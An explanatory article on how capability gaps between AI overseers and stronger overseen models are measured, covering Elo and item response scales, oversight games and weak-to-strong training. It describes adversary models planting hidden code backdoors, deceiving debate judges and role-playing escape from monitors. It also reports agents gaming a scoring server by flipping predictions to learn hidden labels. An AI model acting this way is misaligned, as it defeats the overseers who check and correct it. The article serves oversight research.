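# Measuring the capability gap between AI overseers and the systems they oversee across model generations

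## What a capability gap is, and when two gaps can be compared

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research that studies how to supervise AI systems that may be more capable than their overseers. The overseer can be a person or a weaker, more trusted model, and it checks the work of the overseen system, which is usually the stronger of the two. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) gives the two standard definitions. Amodei and colleagues (2016) described the problem as making effective use of limited human oversight in training, while Bowman and colleagues (2022) emphasized systems that may outperform people at most of the skills a task requires. Most of the work is still experimental, and the 2026 paper found no documented case of a frontier lab using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

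A code reviewer who is slightly less able than the programmer can still catch many faults, but one who is far less able may not be able to follow the code at all. So researchers often state the chance of successful oversight as a function of the capability gap, which is the overseen system's position minus the overseer's position on one stated scale. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) do this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using simulated contests between the two sides that they score like chess games. A gap of 400 is meaningful only if the unit is stated, and it equals a gap of 400 from three years ago only if a point still stands for the same amount of capability.

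### Two formulas

The physicist Arpad Elo devised his rating system for chess players. An Elo rating is a number fitted to wins and losses so that rating differences predict results. If D is the opponent's rating minus the player's own, the player's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(D/400))

In games that allow draws, P is the expected score, with a draw counting as half a win. Equal players have D = 0 and a 50% chance each. A player 400 points behind has a chance of 1 / (1 + 10), or 9.1%. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds against the weaker player by ten, so a player 800 points behind has a chance of about 1%. The 10 and the 400 are chess conventions, as Engels and colleagues note, and carry no information about the players.

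The Elo formula uses only the difference between two ratings, so a player rated 1,200 has the same chance against one rated 1,600 as a player rated 3,200 has against one rated 3,600. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (Neumann and Gros, 2022) gives an equivalent version that shows why. Each player has a positive strength, and a player's chance of winning is their own strength divided by the sum of both players' strengths. The rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength. Doubling every player's strength adds about 120 points to every rating without changing anyone's chance of winning, so an Elo list has no natural zero.

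Most comparisons between AI models come from tests, though, with no opponent at all. For these, testing specialists use an item response model, a formula for the chance of a correct answer given the test-taker's ability and the question's difficulty. The two-parameter version is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the question's difficulty, on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The question's discrimination, a, sets how steeply that chance rises as ability passes difficulty. This is the same curve as Elo's, with the question in place of the opponent. Elo's conventions fix a at about 0.00576 for everyone. A three-parameter version of the model adds a floor for lucky guesses, which matters for multiple-choice tests.

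The scale of θ is arbitrary in two ways, and a few lines of algebra are enough to show it. Pick any positive number A and any number B. Replace every ability θ by Aθ + B, every difficulty b by Ab + B, and every discrimination a by a/A. The quantity inside the exponential becomes

(a/A) × [(Aθ + B) − (Ab + B)] = (a/A) × A(θ − b) = a(θ − b)

which is what it was before. Take a model with ability 2 facing a question of difficulty 1 and discrimination 1.5: its chance is 81.8%. With A = 10 and B = 50 the ability becomes 70, the difficulty 60 and the discrimination 0.15, and the chance is still 81.8%. No quantity of test data could favour one set of numbers over the other.

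Analysts get round this by convention. A common one sets the average ability of the test-takers to 0 and their standard deviation, a measure of spread, to 1. But *Linking Item Response Model Parameters* (van der Linden and Barrett, 2015) points out that two separate analyses using this convention produce different scales, because each applies it to its own group. The same test-taker therefore generally gets a different number in each analysis. Suppose that two models are 2 units apart in a pool with a standard deviation of 1. Next year somebody adds many old, small models and a few very strong ones, and the spread doubles. The convention resets the standard deviation to 1, so the two models are now 1 unit apart, even though neither has changed.

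### What cancels in a gap and what does not

The two arbitrary choices have names. The origin of a scale is its zero point, which B moves. Its unit is the amount of capability that one point stands for, which A changes (a larger A spreads the same capability over more points). Suppose the overseer's true position is O, the overseen system's is S, and one list reports both after the same conversion. The reported gap is

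(A × S + B) − (A × O + B) = A × (S − O)

The capability gap between two models on one list is the difference between their scores. Adding a constant B to every score leaves the gap unchanged, but multiplying every score by A also multiplies the gap by A.

Temperature works the same way. Two rooms at 20 and 30 degrees Celsius are 10 degrees apart. In Fahrenheit they are at 68 and 86, which is 18 degrees apart. The 32 added in the conversion cancels out of the difference, but the factor of 1.8 remains. With temperature, everybody knows that the difference grew because the scale changed, but people comparing capability gaps often don't know when the scale has changed.

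Stretching an Elo scale by 20% turns a 400-point gap into a 480-point gap without changing either player. The weaker player still wins 9.1% of the time, or about one game in eleven, but a reader who puts 480 into the Elo formula predicts 5.9%, or about one in seventeen. If the original ratings come from one model generation and the stretched ratings from the next, that reader will also wrongly report that the gap grew by 80 points.

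The same stretch causes a larger proportional error when the gap is larger. It turns a gap of 100 points into 120 and lowers the predicted chance from 36.0% to 33.4%, which hardly matters. It turns a gap of 800 points into 960 and lowers the predicted chance from 1.0% to 0.4%. Oversight researchers worry most about large gaps, where this error is greatest.

An Elo scale can stretch even though the 400 in its formula is fixed, because the formula links points to results only for the games that produced the ratings. That link can weaken if the keeper of a list carries old ratings forward, or if an analyst uses ratings from one kind of contest to predict another. Even if the keeper refits the list every month, a point is defined by the odds in that particular contest, and the same difference in capability may produce different odds in another.

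The origin cancels only if both models' ratings come from the same list. Overseers are often older models, so someone might take the overseer's rating from an old table and the new system's from a current one. If the current list's zero point has moved so that every model's rating is 60 points higher, a true gap of 400 comes out as 460, and the formula gives 6.6%.

### Saturation

Percentages of correct answers avoid the algebra but have a worse fault, which is that they compress differences in ability near 100%. The logarithm of the odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), equals a(θ − b) in the item response formula, so for a given question it rises linearly with ability. Going from 50% to 54% correct adds 0.16 to the log-odds, while going from 95% to 99% adds 1.65, about ten times as much, although both are gains of four percentage points.

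The effect can make a gap in scores badly misleading. Suppose every question on a test has difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, and an overseer has ability 0 while the system it oversees has ability 2. They score 50% and 88%, a difference of 38 points. In the next generation both abilities rise by 2, so the gap in ability is the same, but the scores are now 88% and 98%, a difference of 10 points. After another rise of 2, they are 98.2% and 99.8%. Anyone following the percentages would think the overseer was catching up fast, even though the gap in ability is still 2.

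Converting scores to log-odds only partly solves this problem, because near a perfect score the log-odds change sharply with each answer. On a test of 200 questions, one more correct answer raises the log-odds of a model at 50% by 0.02. Going from 198 correct to 199 raises them by 0.70, and a single error in the answer key could account for that. With all 200 correct, the log-odds are infinite. Moses (2025), in *Scaling, Equating, and Linking*, notes the same problem with maximum likelihood, the standard method of estimating ability, which gives no finite estimate for a test-taker who gets everything right.

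A benchmark is saturated when it is too easy to separate the models taking it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for saturation. The top models must be statistically indistinguishable, and their scores must be close to the highest that the benchmark seems to allow. If the top models bunch together well below that ceiling, the paper calls it stagnation, and a better kind of model may still spread them out. The paper's saturation index divides the difference between the best and fifth-best scores by the expected noise, then converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. The noise estimate uses the square root of the number of questions instead of the full number, so that very large benchmarks don't dominate. By this formula, a benchmark of 10,000 questions with a best score of 95% and a fifth-best score of 94% has an index of 0.91, which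 the paper classes as very high. If the fifth-best score is 90%, the index is 0.16.

Nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks assessed with the index were saturated, and older benchmarks were saturated more often. The index describes only the leading models. A weak overseer may still score well below them on a saturated benchmark. The test then correctly shows that a gap exists but understates its size, because the stronger model has reached the test's ceiling.

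### Ordinal and interval scales

The psychologist S. S. Stevens set out the usual vocabulary for measurement scales in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), which classifies scales by which conversions of the numbers preserve the information in them. An ordinal scale, like the hardness scale for minerals, records only order, so any conversion that keeps the order is as good as the original. On an interval scale, equal numerical differences stand for equal differences in the thing measured. Only conversions of the form x′ = ax + b, with a positive, preserve this, as between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

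Squaring the scores is a quick test of whether gaps on a scale can be compared. Three models that score 10, 20 and 30 are evenly spaced. Their squared scores are 100, 400 and 900, which keep the same order but have gaps of 300 and 500. If the squared scores would serve just as well, the original scale is only ordinal, and the equal gaps result from the choice of scale rather than from the models.

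A gap is a difference, so comparing the sizes of two gaps generally requires an interval scale. The exception is when the new overseer is no better than the old one, the new system is no worse than its predecessor, and at least one of them has changed. The new gap then contains the old one, so it is larger on any scale that preserves the order. But overseers usually improve too, and when both the overseer and the system have improved, we cannot tell from an ordinal scale whether the gap grew.

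*The Evolution of the Black-White Test Score Gap in Grades K-3* (Bond and Lang, 2012) shows how much the measured growth of a gap can depend on the choice of scale. Bond and Lang compared the reading scores of Black and white children in the United States from kindergarten to third grade. In one of the two surveys they used, the gap on the published scale grew from 0.25 to 0.61 standard deviations. They then changed the spacing between scores while keeping every child's rank. On some of the resulting scales the gap did not grow over those years, and on others it grew twice as much as on the published scale.

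Their small invented example shows how the size of a gap depends on how skills are scored. Twenty Black and twenty white children take a test of three skills that build on one another. In each group, two children have mastered none of the skills and two have mastered all three. Of the remaining sixteen in each group, fourteen Black children and two white children have mastered one skill, and the rest have mastered two. Counting each skill as one point gives a gap of 0.6 points, or 0.73 standard deviations. If the second skill is worth almost nothing, the gap vanishes. If it is worth nearly all the points, the gap is 1.20 standard deviations. The test provides no basis for choosing among these scorings.

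Moses reports that specialists often treat raw test scores as an ordinal measure of ability, but disagree about what kind of scale the abilities from the two-parameter model form. The argument for an interval scale is the algebra above, which shows that the formula's predictions survive changes of origin and unit. But this argument assumes the formula. If we stretch the ability scale unevenly and redraw each question's curve to match, every prediction is still unchanged, though the curves are no longer logistic. The equal spacing therefore comes from a decision to keep the logistic shape, which the data do not require. Questions with different discriminations add a further difficulty because their curves cross, so the question that is harder for weak models can be the easier one for strong models.

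Even so, gaps are still worth measuring. Moses also recalls that the test theorists Lord and Novick, in 1968, treated such scales as interval scales and judged them by their usefulness. More concretely, Bond and Lang suggest tying the scores to an outcome that people care about, such as later earnings. For oversight, the obvious outcome is how often the overseer catches what it should. If equal gaps on a scale corresponded to equal odds of catching it, the scale would at least be consistent in the way that matters for oversight.

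### What changes between generations

From one model generation to the next, three things change: the models, the questions and the comparison pool.

A capability gap is supposed to reflect the changes that new models bring. Developers release stronger systems, and overseers are replaced too, so the capabilities of both change, though not necessarily at the same rate.

Test questions change because models come to answer nearly all the old ones correctly. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) reports that several frontier models have passed 90% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 give no score for it or for the mathematics test MATH-500. Developers now favour harder tests such as GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam, though the paper notes that a developer may also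 drop a test for reasons of cost or positioning. An older overseer may then have scores only on the retired tests and a new system only on their successors, leaving no shared scale. A new set of questions can change both the origin and the unit of a scale, so school testing programmes carry some anchor questions over from one year's test to the next.

The comparison pool is the set of models whose results determine every model's score, and it changes as weak models leave and strong ones enter. If the scale's maintainers hold the pool's average score constant, this turnover shifts all scores by the same amount, so the gap between two models on the same list stays the same. If they also hold the spread of scores constant, the turnover changes the scale's unit and therefore the size of the gap.

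## Oversight games scored on an Elo scale

The United States sets numerical safety limits for some dangerous technologies. Civilian aircraft must have a fatality rate below one per 100,000 flight hours, and nuclear reactors must have a core damage frequency below one in 10,000 per year. Engels and colleagues wanted to take a first step towards such a number for AI oversight, where most earlier arguments had been qualitative. They had language models play games in which one model oversees another, and measured how the overseer's chance of winning depends on the capability gap. They then extrapolated to wider gaps than they had tested, and their best-known figures are success rates at a gap of 400 points. The points come from Chatbot Arena, a public ranking of language models whose pool and ratings keep changing, so a 400-point gap on a later list may not represent the same difference in capability.

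### Two ratings for every model

Each game has an overseer, called the Guard, and an adversary, called Houdini, which is the overseen system under instructions to defeat the oversight. Each game ends in a win for one side. The study paired each of fourteen language models as overseer with each of the fourteen as adversary, over many games. The results form a 14-by-14 table in which each cell gives the share of games that one overseer won against one adversary.

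The 196 win rates are hard to take in, so the next step reduces them to 28 ratings. Each model gets one rating as an overseer and another as an adversary, because catching a deception and carrying one out are different skills. The Elo formula turns the difference between an overseer's rating and an adversary's into the overseer's chance of winning.

A computer then searches for the ratings that make the observed results most probable. If w is the observed win rate in a cell and P is the predicted one, it maximizes the sum of

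w ln P + (1 − w) ln(1 − P)

over all the cells. Repeating the fit on 200 random resamplings of the data shows how uncertain each rating is.

Overseers never play other overseers, so the fit can compare two of them only through adversaries both have faced. Overseer and adversary ratings share the same zero point, so adding 500 points to the overseers alone would change every prediction. The difference between a model's overseer rating and its adversary rating is therefore meaningful. A model rated 1,100 as an overseer and 1,000 as an adversary should win 64% of the time when it oversees a copy of itself, so the game favours the overseer at that level of skill.

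These ratings measure skill at one game. To find out how oversight changes as models improve, Engels and colleagues plotted them against Chatbot Arena ratings, a measure of general capability based on people's votes for the better of two models' answers. The fourteen models' Arena ratings ranged from 1,103 for a small Llama model to 1,377 for a version of GPT-4o. Both scales use the Elo formula with the same scaling constant of 400, but a difference in Arena ratings gives the odds that a voter prefers one model's answer, while a difference in game ratings gives the odds of winning that game.

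### A curve with two plateaus

Greater general capability improves skill at a game only between two extremes. At the low end, a toddler who can't make legal chess moves loses every game, and so does a slightly cleverer toddler. At the high end, two players who have mastered noughts and crosses always draw, even if one is much cleverer than the other.

The paper's curve has a flat part at each end and a straight slope in the middle. If g is general capability, the rating at the game is

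E₁ when g is at or below g₁

E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂

E₂ when g is at or above g₂

The lower plateau, E₁, is for models that are too weak to play properly, and the upper plateau, E₂, is for models that can't play any better. The slope α is the number of points a model gains at the game for each extra point of general capability. Suppose the slope is 2, the lower plateau ends at a general capability of 1,150 and the upper one begins at 1,300. A model at 1,200 is then 100 points better at the game than one at 1,150, but models at 1,300 and 1,400 are equally good at it.

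A curve with four parameters can overfit fourteen data points, so the study also fitted a straight line, a line with only the lower plateau and a line with only the upper one. It chose among the four models with the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalizes each extra parameter. A plateau is therefore kept only if it improves the fit enough to outweigh the penalty.

Engels and colleagues checked the curve with a simple counting game, where they expected to see all three parts. In Counting-to-21, two players take turns counting up from 1, each saying one to four numbers per turn, and whoever says 21 wins. The first player can always win by saying only "1" and then stopping at 6, 11, 16 and 21. To do this, the first player answers one number with four, two with three, and so on, so that each pair of turns adds five. Each language model wrote a program to play the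 game, and the programs then played one another.

The ratings followed the expected curve. They were flat among the weakest models, whose programs often broke the rules, then rose roughly in a straight line and levelled off among the strongest models, whose programs had found the winning method. On the upper plateau, programs that moved first had higher ratings than programs that moved second, as they should in a game the first player can always win. These results support the curve, but they come from a game whose perfect strategy fits in one sentence. Real oversight tasks may have no upper plateau, or one that nobody has reached.

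### The four oversight games

In the party game Mafia, five villagers, who act as the overseers, try to identify the player who is secretly the Mafia and vote them out. Performance in both roles improved roughly linearly with general capability, with a steeper slope for the overseers. The study tested only one line-up, with a single Mafia player, and the slopes could differ in others.

In Debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question over three rounds, and the overseer judges which side is right without seeing the source text. More capable judges did better, but more capable debaters were hardly any harder to judge. This may be partly because both debaters count as the adversary, so a more capable adversary also argues the true side better. The main result comes from 20 questions in TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Two other question sets gave a similar pattern,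 but on a fourth, BoolQ, neither judges nor debaters improved much. The setup also assumes that the debaters oppose each other, but advanced systems might cooperate to mislead the judge.

In Backdoor Code, the adversary edits a program to plant a hidden fault and the overseer reviews the edited code. The adversary's slope is steep and the overseer's is nearly flat, which is bad for safety, although overseers start from a higher level. Even the strongest adversaries barely exceeded a 50% success rate against the weakest overseers. All 225 programming problems were single-file exercises, much simpler than real software.

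The adversary's steep slope in this game mostly reflects programming ability. An adversary loses if the overseer catches its planted fault or if the fault doesn't work, and more capable adversaries won more often because more of their faults worked. When a fault did work, a more capable adversary was no better at getting it past a given overseer. Once nearly every fault works, adversaries can't improve much further this way, and their line could level off.

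Wargames simulates five months in which one model plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company and another plays its monitor. A third model narrates the story and decides who won. More capable monitors did better, while the escaping side's rating stayed mostly flat as capability increased. The study ran 50 games for each pair of models and excluded Claude 3.5 Haiku because it kept refusing to play. Engels and colleagues note that role-playing an escape is very different from actually attempting one.

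The narrator was always Gemini 2.0 Flash, which helps consistency within the study. But the narrator is part of the measurement, so rerunning the game with a newer one might change the verdicts even for the same two players. If later studies kept the old narrator, it would eventually be judging plans by models far more capable than itself.

### Nested oversight as a product of probabilities

Nested scalable oversight divides a wide capability gap into smaller steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If that succeeds, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer of a still stronger one, and so on up to the system that people want to use. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step. If each of three steps has an 80% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is about 51%.

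More steps make each step easier but add another chance to fail. Engels and colleagues looked for the best compromise, using steps of equal size on the general scale. The calculation is simplest when both slopes are 1. Let Δ be the general gap between the first overseer and the final system, let n be the number of steps, and let e be the overseer's advantage at the game when both players have equal general capability. The adversary then leads by Δ/n − e points at each step, and the chance of overall success is

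P = [1 / (1 + 10^((Δ/n − e)/400))]^n

If the gap is 1,200 points and the game gives the overseer an advantage of 400, the adversary leads by 800 points in a single step and oversight succeeds 1.0% of the time. The chance of success rises to 5.8% with two steps and 12.5% with three, where each step is an even contest. It peaks at 19.2% with six steps and falls to 18.9% with seven. Nesting therefore makes success up to about nineteen times as likely, but oversight still fails about four times out of five.

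If the overseer has no advantage (e = 0), nesting lowers the chance of success. With a gap of 400 points, a single step succeeds 9.1% of the time. Two steps of 200 points each have a 24.0% chance, or 5.8% together, and three equal steps have a 3.2% chance together. The overseer is still the weaker player at every step, and the game does nothing to offset that. Adding a step makes the others easier, but never by enough to make up for the extra chance to fail.

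In games that favour the overseer very strongly, the paper derives a simple rule for the best number of steps:

n = Δ × ln(10) / 400

This is about one step per 174 points of general capability. A gap of 1,500 points gives 8.6 steps, and a direct search over whole numbers gives nine. When the two slopes differ, the overseer's advantage changes from step to step. In Backdoor Code, the adversary gains on the overseer as both become more capable, so later steps are harder than earlier ones.

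The formula multiplies the chances as though the steps were independent. If an overseer misses a flaw at one step, the flawed model becomes the overseer at the next, and the errors may compound. The study tested only single-step games and calculated the nested results from them. Those calculations cover only equal steps, and Engels and colleagues note that unequal steps might work better.

### The results at 400 points

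The conference version of the paper by Engels and colleagues reports that, at a general gap of 400 Elo points, nested oversight succeeds 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. These rates fall further at wider gaps. Another version reports 51.4% for Debate and 9.8% for Wargames, so the order of Backdoor Code and Wargames means little.

Debate's apparent lead may partly reflect guessing, since a judge choosing at random would pick the right side half the time. If the 51.7% comes from a single step, the judge barely beats chance. If it comes from two steps, each has about a 72% chance of success, which is more impressive. In Backdoor Code, the overseer can't count on winning half its games by guessing, because the outcome also depends on how often the adversary's faults work. The Elo formula doesn't adjust for this difference because, unlike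 the three-parameter item response model, it has no floor for guessing.

Wargames has the lowest oversight success rate even though its slopes favour the overseer. The adversary won most of the games in the study, so even improving monitors started at a large disadvantage. The slopes measure how oversight changes with capability, so a favourable slope doesn't mean that oversight works now.

No pair of models in the study had a gap of 400 points, since the weakest and strongest are 274 points apart. The published rates therefore assume that the fitted lines continue straight, with no upper plateau. This assumption matters a great deal for Backdoor Code, where the overseers won about half their games or more in nearly every pairing played. For the overseer's chance of winning a single game to fall from 50% to 10%, the adversary's rating at this game would have to rise another 382 points. That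 would happen only if the adversary's line stayed steep, and the line rose mainly because more of the planted faults worked.

There is also an error in the opposite direction, because the adversaries were only prompted to deceive, and models trained to deceive might be better at it. These results don't show which error is larger. The rates are best taken as an illustration of the method, and Engels and colleagues leave open whether scalable oversight will work in practice.

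### When the general scale changes

Even if the lines and their extensions are exactly right, a reader who uses them with a newer Chatbot Arena list may still get the wrong answer.

Let the overseer's general rating be x and the gap be Δ. The overseer's line has slope m and height a, so its rating at the game is a + mx. The adversary's line has slope M and height A, and its rating is A + M(x + Δ). In a single contest, the adversary leads by

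(A − a) + (M − m)x + MΔ

Stretching the general scale by a factor k multiplies every distance in Arena points by k. The games haven't changed, so refitting the lines divides both slopes by k. The last term becomes (M/k) × kΔ, which is still MΔ, and the other terms also stay the same once the heights are refitted. The stretch therefore doesn't change the result if the slopes and ratings come from the same list, but combining old slopes with new ratings gives a wrong result.

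In an invented game where both slopes are 1 and equally capable players have an even chance, an overseer at 1,200 wins 9.1% of the time against an adversary at 1,600. Stretching the scale by 25% around 1,200 moves the same adversary to 1,700. With the old slope of 1, the adversary's predicted lead is 500 points and the overseer's chance of winning is 5.3%. Refitting gives a slope of 0.8, so the lead is 0.8 × 500 = 400 points and the chance is the correct 9.1%.

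The same problem affects anyone who looks up "400 points" in the published results. After the 25% stretch, two models 400 points apart on the new list would be only 320 points apart on the old one, so the overseer's real chance of winning is 13.7%, and the 9.1% from the lookup is too pessimistic. If the scale had instead shrunk by 20%, a 400-point gap would correspond to 500 old points and a 5.3% chance, so the same 9.1% would be too optimistic. The stretch also changes the rule for nested oversight in very favourable games, from one step about every 174 points with the old slope of 1 to one about every 217.

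A shift in the origin of the Arena scale can also make the predictions wrong, even though it cancels out of the capability gap. The term (M − m)x contains the overseer's own rating, and it vanishes only if the two slopes are equal. Suppose the adversary's slope is 0, the overseer's is 1 and the contest is even. If every model's Arena rating rises by 60 points for reasons unrelated to capability, the old lines put the overseer's game rating 60 points too high. They then predict that the overseer has a 58.5% chance of winning, when the true chance is still 50%.

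Which kind of drift matters more depends on the game. The width of the gap affects the result only through the adversary's slope. That slope is steep in Backdoor Code, so a stretched scale causes a large error. It is nearly flat in Debate, so the width of the gap hardly affects a single contest, but the judge's own level matters and a shifted origin would distort it. A single success rate for "a gap of 400" is incomplete unless the overseer's and adversary's slopes are equal, because the rate also depends on the overseer's own level.

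The published rates apply only to ratings on the scale that produced them. Applying the method to a later generation requires a new fit, in which new models play both roles and all general ratings come from one current list. If the slopes are lower, either the general scale has stretched or extra capability now improves models' play in these games less. Including some of the original fourteen models in the new fit helps distinguish these explanations. If those models are 25% further apart on the new list than on the old one, the scale has stretched. If their spacing hasn't changed and the newest models still fall below the line from the original fit, the game has probably begun to saturate.

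### The choice of general scale

Engels and colleagues use Chatbot Arena only as a stand-in for general capability, and their data give a reason for caution. In Counting-to-21, a few of the ratings for playing first lay well off the curve. They suggest that some models give answers people like without being more intelligent, which raises their Arena ratings. If developers learn to please voters faster than they improve their models' other skills, the ratings at the top will spread out with no matching gain at the games, which would look much like a stretch.

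Developers can also affect their ratings by choosing which scores to publish. Import AI (2025), a newsletter, quotes researchers who counted as many as 27 Meta models in private testing on Chatbot Arena in one month before the release of Llama 4. A developer who tests many versions and publishes only the best score tends to get an inflated rating. Because this affects only some models, no single conversion of the whole scale can correct it.

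*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) studies training in which one language model, the judge, supplies the reward for another, and relates the trained model's Elo rating to both models' parameter counts. When the models didn't reason before answering, each doubling of the judge's size was associated with a best rating about 145 points higher, and each doubling of the trained model's size with one about 186 points higher. With reasoning, both figures were about 113. The fit uses six coefficients for only 16 configurations and misses by about 52 points on average, so the paper doesn't present it as a universal law.

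A doubling of parameter count is a useful unit because it stays the same over time. A judge with 4 billion parameters and a model with 32 billion are three doublings apart in any year. But parameter count is only loosely related to capability, and developers keep getting more capability out of a given size, so three doublings may not represent the same capability gap from one generation to the next.

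A general scale is also of limited use if general capability doesn't make a model a better overseer. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine models as monitors and found no clear link between their capability and how far they fell short, though a sample that small could reveal only a strong link.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) makes a much weaker assumption, that a more capable model is more accurate. Its formal model has a judge and two advisers, at least one of them more capable than the judge, and a single rising curve that maps capability to accuracy. The curve can have any shape, so an ordinal capability scale, which only ranks the models, is enough. But order alone doesn't determine how often oversight succeeds at a gap of 400 points, or whether a gap of 400 is twice as bad as a gap of 200.

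## Weak-to-strong training and the share of the gap recovered

In Engels and colleagues' games, the overseer judges what a stronger model has already done. A weak overseer can also act earlier, by labelling the stronger model's training examples. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measured how much of the stronger model's capability such training brings out. Developers steer their models mainly with human ratings of answers, which works as long as people can tell good answers from bad. Nobody could yet test what happens when a model writes a million lines of code that its raters can't follow, so the OpenAI team used a small language model in place of the human and a large one in place of the superhuman system.

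Their measure, performance gap recovered, expresses the result as a share of the gap between the two models. Multiplying all scores by a constant changes the size of the gap but not this share, so the share doesn't show how wide the gap was.

### Three training runs

Researchers first train a small model on the correct labels for half of a dataset, which makes it the weak supervisor. It then labels the other half, with some mistakes, and a large model trains on those flawed labels. This is the strong student. Another copy of the large model trains on correct labels, and its score is the strong ceiling. All three models take the same test, and

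performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong − weak) / (strong ceiling − weak)

where "weak-to-strong" is the student's score. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the ceiling model 90%, the student has recovered 15 of 30 points, or 50%. A student that only matches its supervisor has recovered nothing, and one that does worse has a negative share.

With unlimited data and a perfect fit, a student would copy the mistakes in its supervisor's labels and recover 0% of the gap. Burns and colleagues hoped that a large model would already have most of the abilities a task requires, so that the labels would only need to specify the task and the student could outperform its supervisor. Consistent with this, larger students agreed with their supervisors' errors less often than smaller students did.

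### The results from 2023

The models came from the GPT-4 family and spanned seven orders of magnitude in training compute. On 22 language tasks, all converted to binary classification, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. Adding a training term that rewarded the student for confident predictions, even when they contradicted the labels, raised the median share of the gap recovered from about 25% to nearly 80% for the pair of models furthest apart in compute.

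Results differed on chess puzzles, where the model had to find the best move. Students of the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of the gap, while students only a little larger than their supervisors sometimes recovered over 40%. Training a chain of intermediate models, each labelling data for the next, helped on chess, but it helped little on the language tasks and not at all on reward modelling.

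Reward modelling means predicting which of two chatbot replies a person preferred, and developers use these predictions to train their assistants. On this task, the students usually recovered about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. This was the task closest to real alignment work, so its poor result deserves more weight than the good results on language tests. Even those good results may be too high, because the large models' original training data probably included similar questions with human-level answers.

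### Later uses of the measure

In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) used a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model as the student. On science questions, with the much older GPT-2 as supervisor, ordinary training recovered 46% of the gap. Their own method recovered 65% by letting the student label the questions it probably knew. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, training with the confidence term from 2023 recovered −10.8% of the gap, because the student scored 62.2%, below GPT-2's 64.9%.

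By 2026, researchers were using AI agents to increase the share of the gap recovered. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents a 0.5-billion-parameter supervisor, a 4-billion-parameter student and a server that returned the share recovered for each attempt. Two researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods on a dataset of chat preferences and reached 23%. The agents reached 97% within five days, for about $18,000. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the same study, reports that the agents' best method later recovered 94% on mathematics and 47% on coding. When the team tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain of 0.5 points was within the noise.

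Some agents also found ways to cheat. The server held the correct labels, and because the weak and ceiling scores were fixed, the share recovered rose whenever accuracy did. An agent could therefore change one prediction, resubmit, and learn the correct label from whether the share rose or fell. Anthropic says the team detected and disqualified the entries that relied on cheating.

### What cancels in the ratio

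Let W be the weak score, S the student's and C the ceiling. If a new version of the scale multiplies every score by A and adds B, the share becomes

[(A × S + B) − (A × W + B)] / [(A × C + B) − (A × W + B)] = A(S − W) / A(C − W) = (S − W) / (C − W)

B cancels out of a capability gap, but A remains. In the share of the gap recovered, A cancels too, because it multiplies both the numerator and the denominator. For example, guessing scores 50% on a test with two options per question, so an analyst might rescale the scores so that guessing gets 0 and a perfect score gets 100. The earlier scores of 60%, 75% and 90% then become 20, 50 and 80, and the student has still recovered 50% of the gap.

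Theorists often measure error instead of success. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) calculates the share from excess risk, the average error beyond the minimum that noise in the data makes unavoidable. Subtracting this same minimum from every model's error doesn't change the share. Because the share has no unit, researchers can combine tasks with different scales, as Burns and colleagues did when they took medians over their language tasks.

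The conversion cancels out only if it is the same for all three scores. Suppose researchers retest only the student and the ceiling model, on a new version of the test that is five points easier. The weak supervisor's score stays at 60%, while the student's rises from 75% to 80% and the ceiling model's from 90% to 95%. The share of the gap recovered rises from 50% to 57%, although no model has changed. Retesting the weak supervisor on the new version would fix this.

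### Accuracy and log-odds give different shares

A conversion that bends the scale does change the share. Log-odds are such a conversion, since they spread out scores near 100%. Lang and colleagues ran ordinary training on the science questions with two different supervisors, and the order of the two results depends on the scale:

| Weak supervisor | Weak score | Student's score | Ceiling | Share recovered in accuracy | Share recovered in log-odds |
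|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64.7% | 77.9% | 93.4% | 46.0% | 32.0% |
| Qwen-1.8B | 83.8% | 88.1% | 93.4% | 44.8% | 35.6% |

The weaker supervisor's student recovered a slightly larger share of the gap when measured in accuracy, but a slightly smaller share when measured in log-odds. Both columns are based on the same test results, so the results can't be used to determine which column is right.

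Measures of error have the same problem. *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) applies the formula to the risk in linear regression, where risk is normally the average squared error. If the supervisor's squared error is 4, the student's 2.25 and the ceiling model's 1, the share recovered is 58%. The square roots of these errors, which many people find easier to interpret, are 2, 1.5 and 1, and they give a share of 50%. A difference of a few points between two published shares therefore means little unless both use the same measure, and it sometimes means little even when they do.

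### A small denominator

Saturation is a more serious problem. Suppose the weak supervisor scores 95% on a test of 1,000 questions, the student 96% and the ceiling model 97%. The student has recovered 50% of the gap, but the gap is only 20 questions. Five more correct answers would raise the share recovered to 75%, and a 1% error rate in the answer key would affect ten questions, half the gap.

If the three scores vary independently, the standard error of the share is about 38 percentage points, which makes it hard to tell a student that recovered nothing from one that recovered everything. With scores of 60%, 75% and 90% on a test of the same length, the standard error is about 5.5 points. The saturated test would need roughly 48,000 questions to match that. Because the models answer the same questions, their errors are correlated, which reduces the noise somewhat, but differences between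 training runs add to it. On a test of only 200 questions, the ceiling model would score below the weak supervisor about 15% of the time, making the formula's denominator negative.

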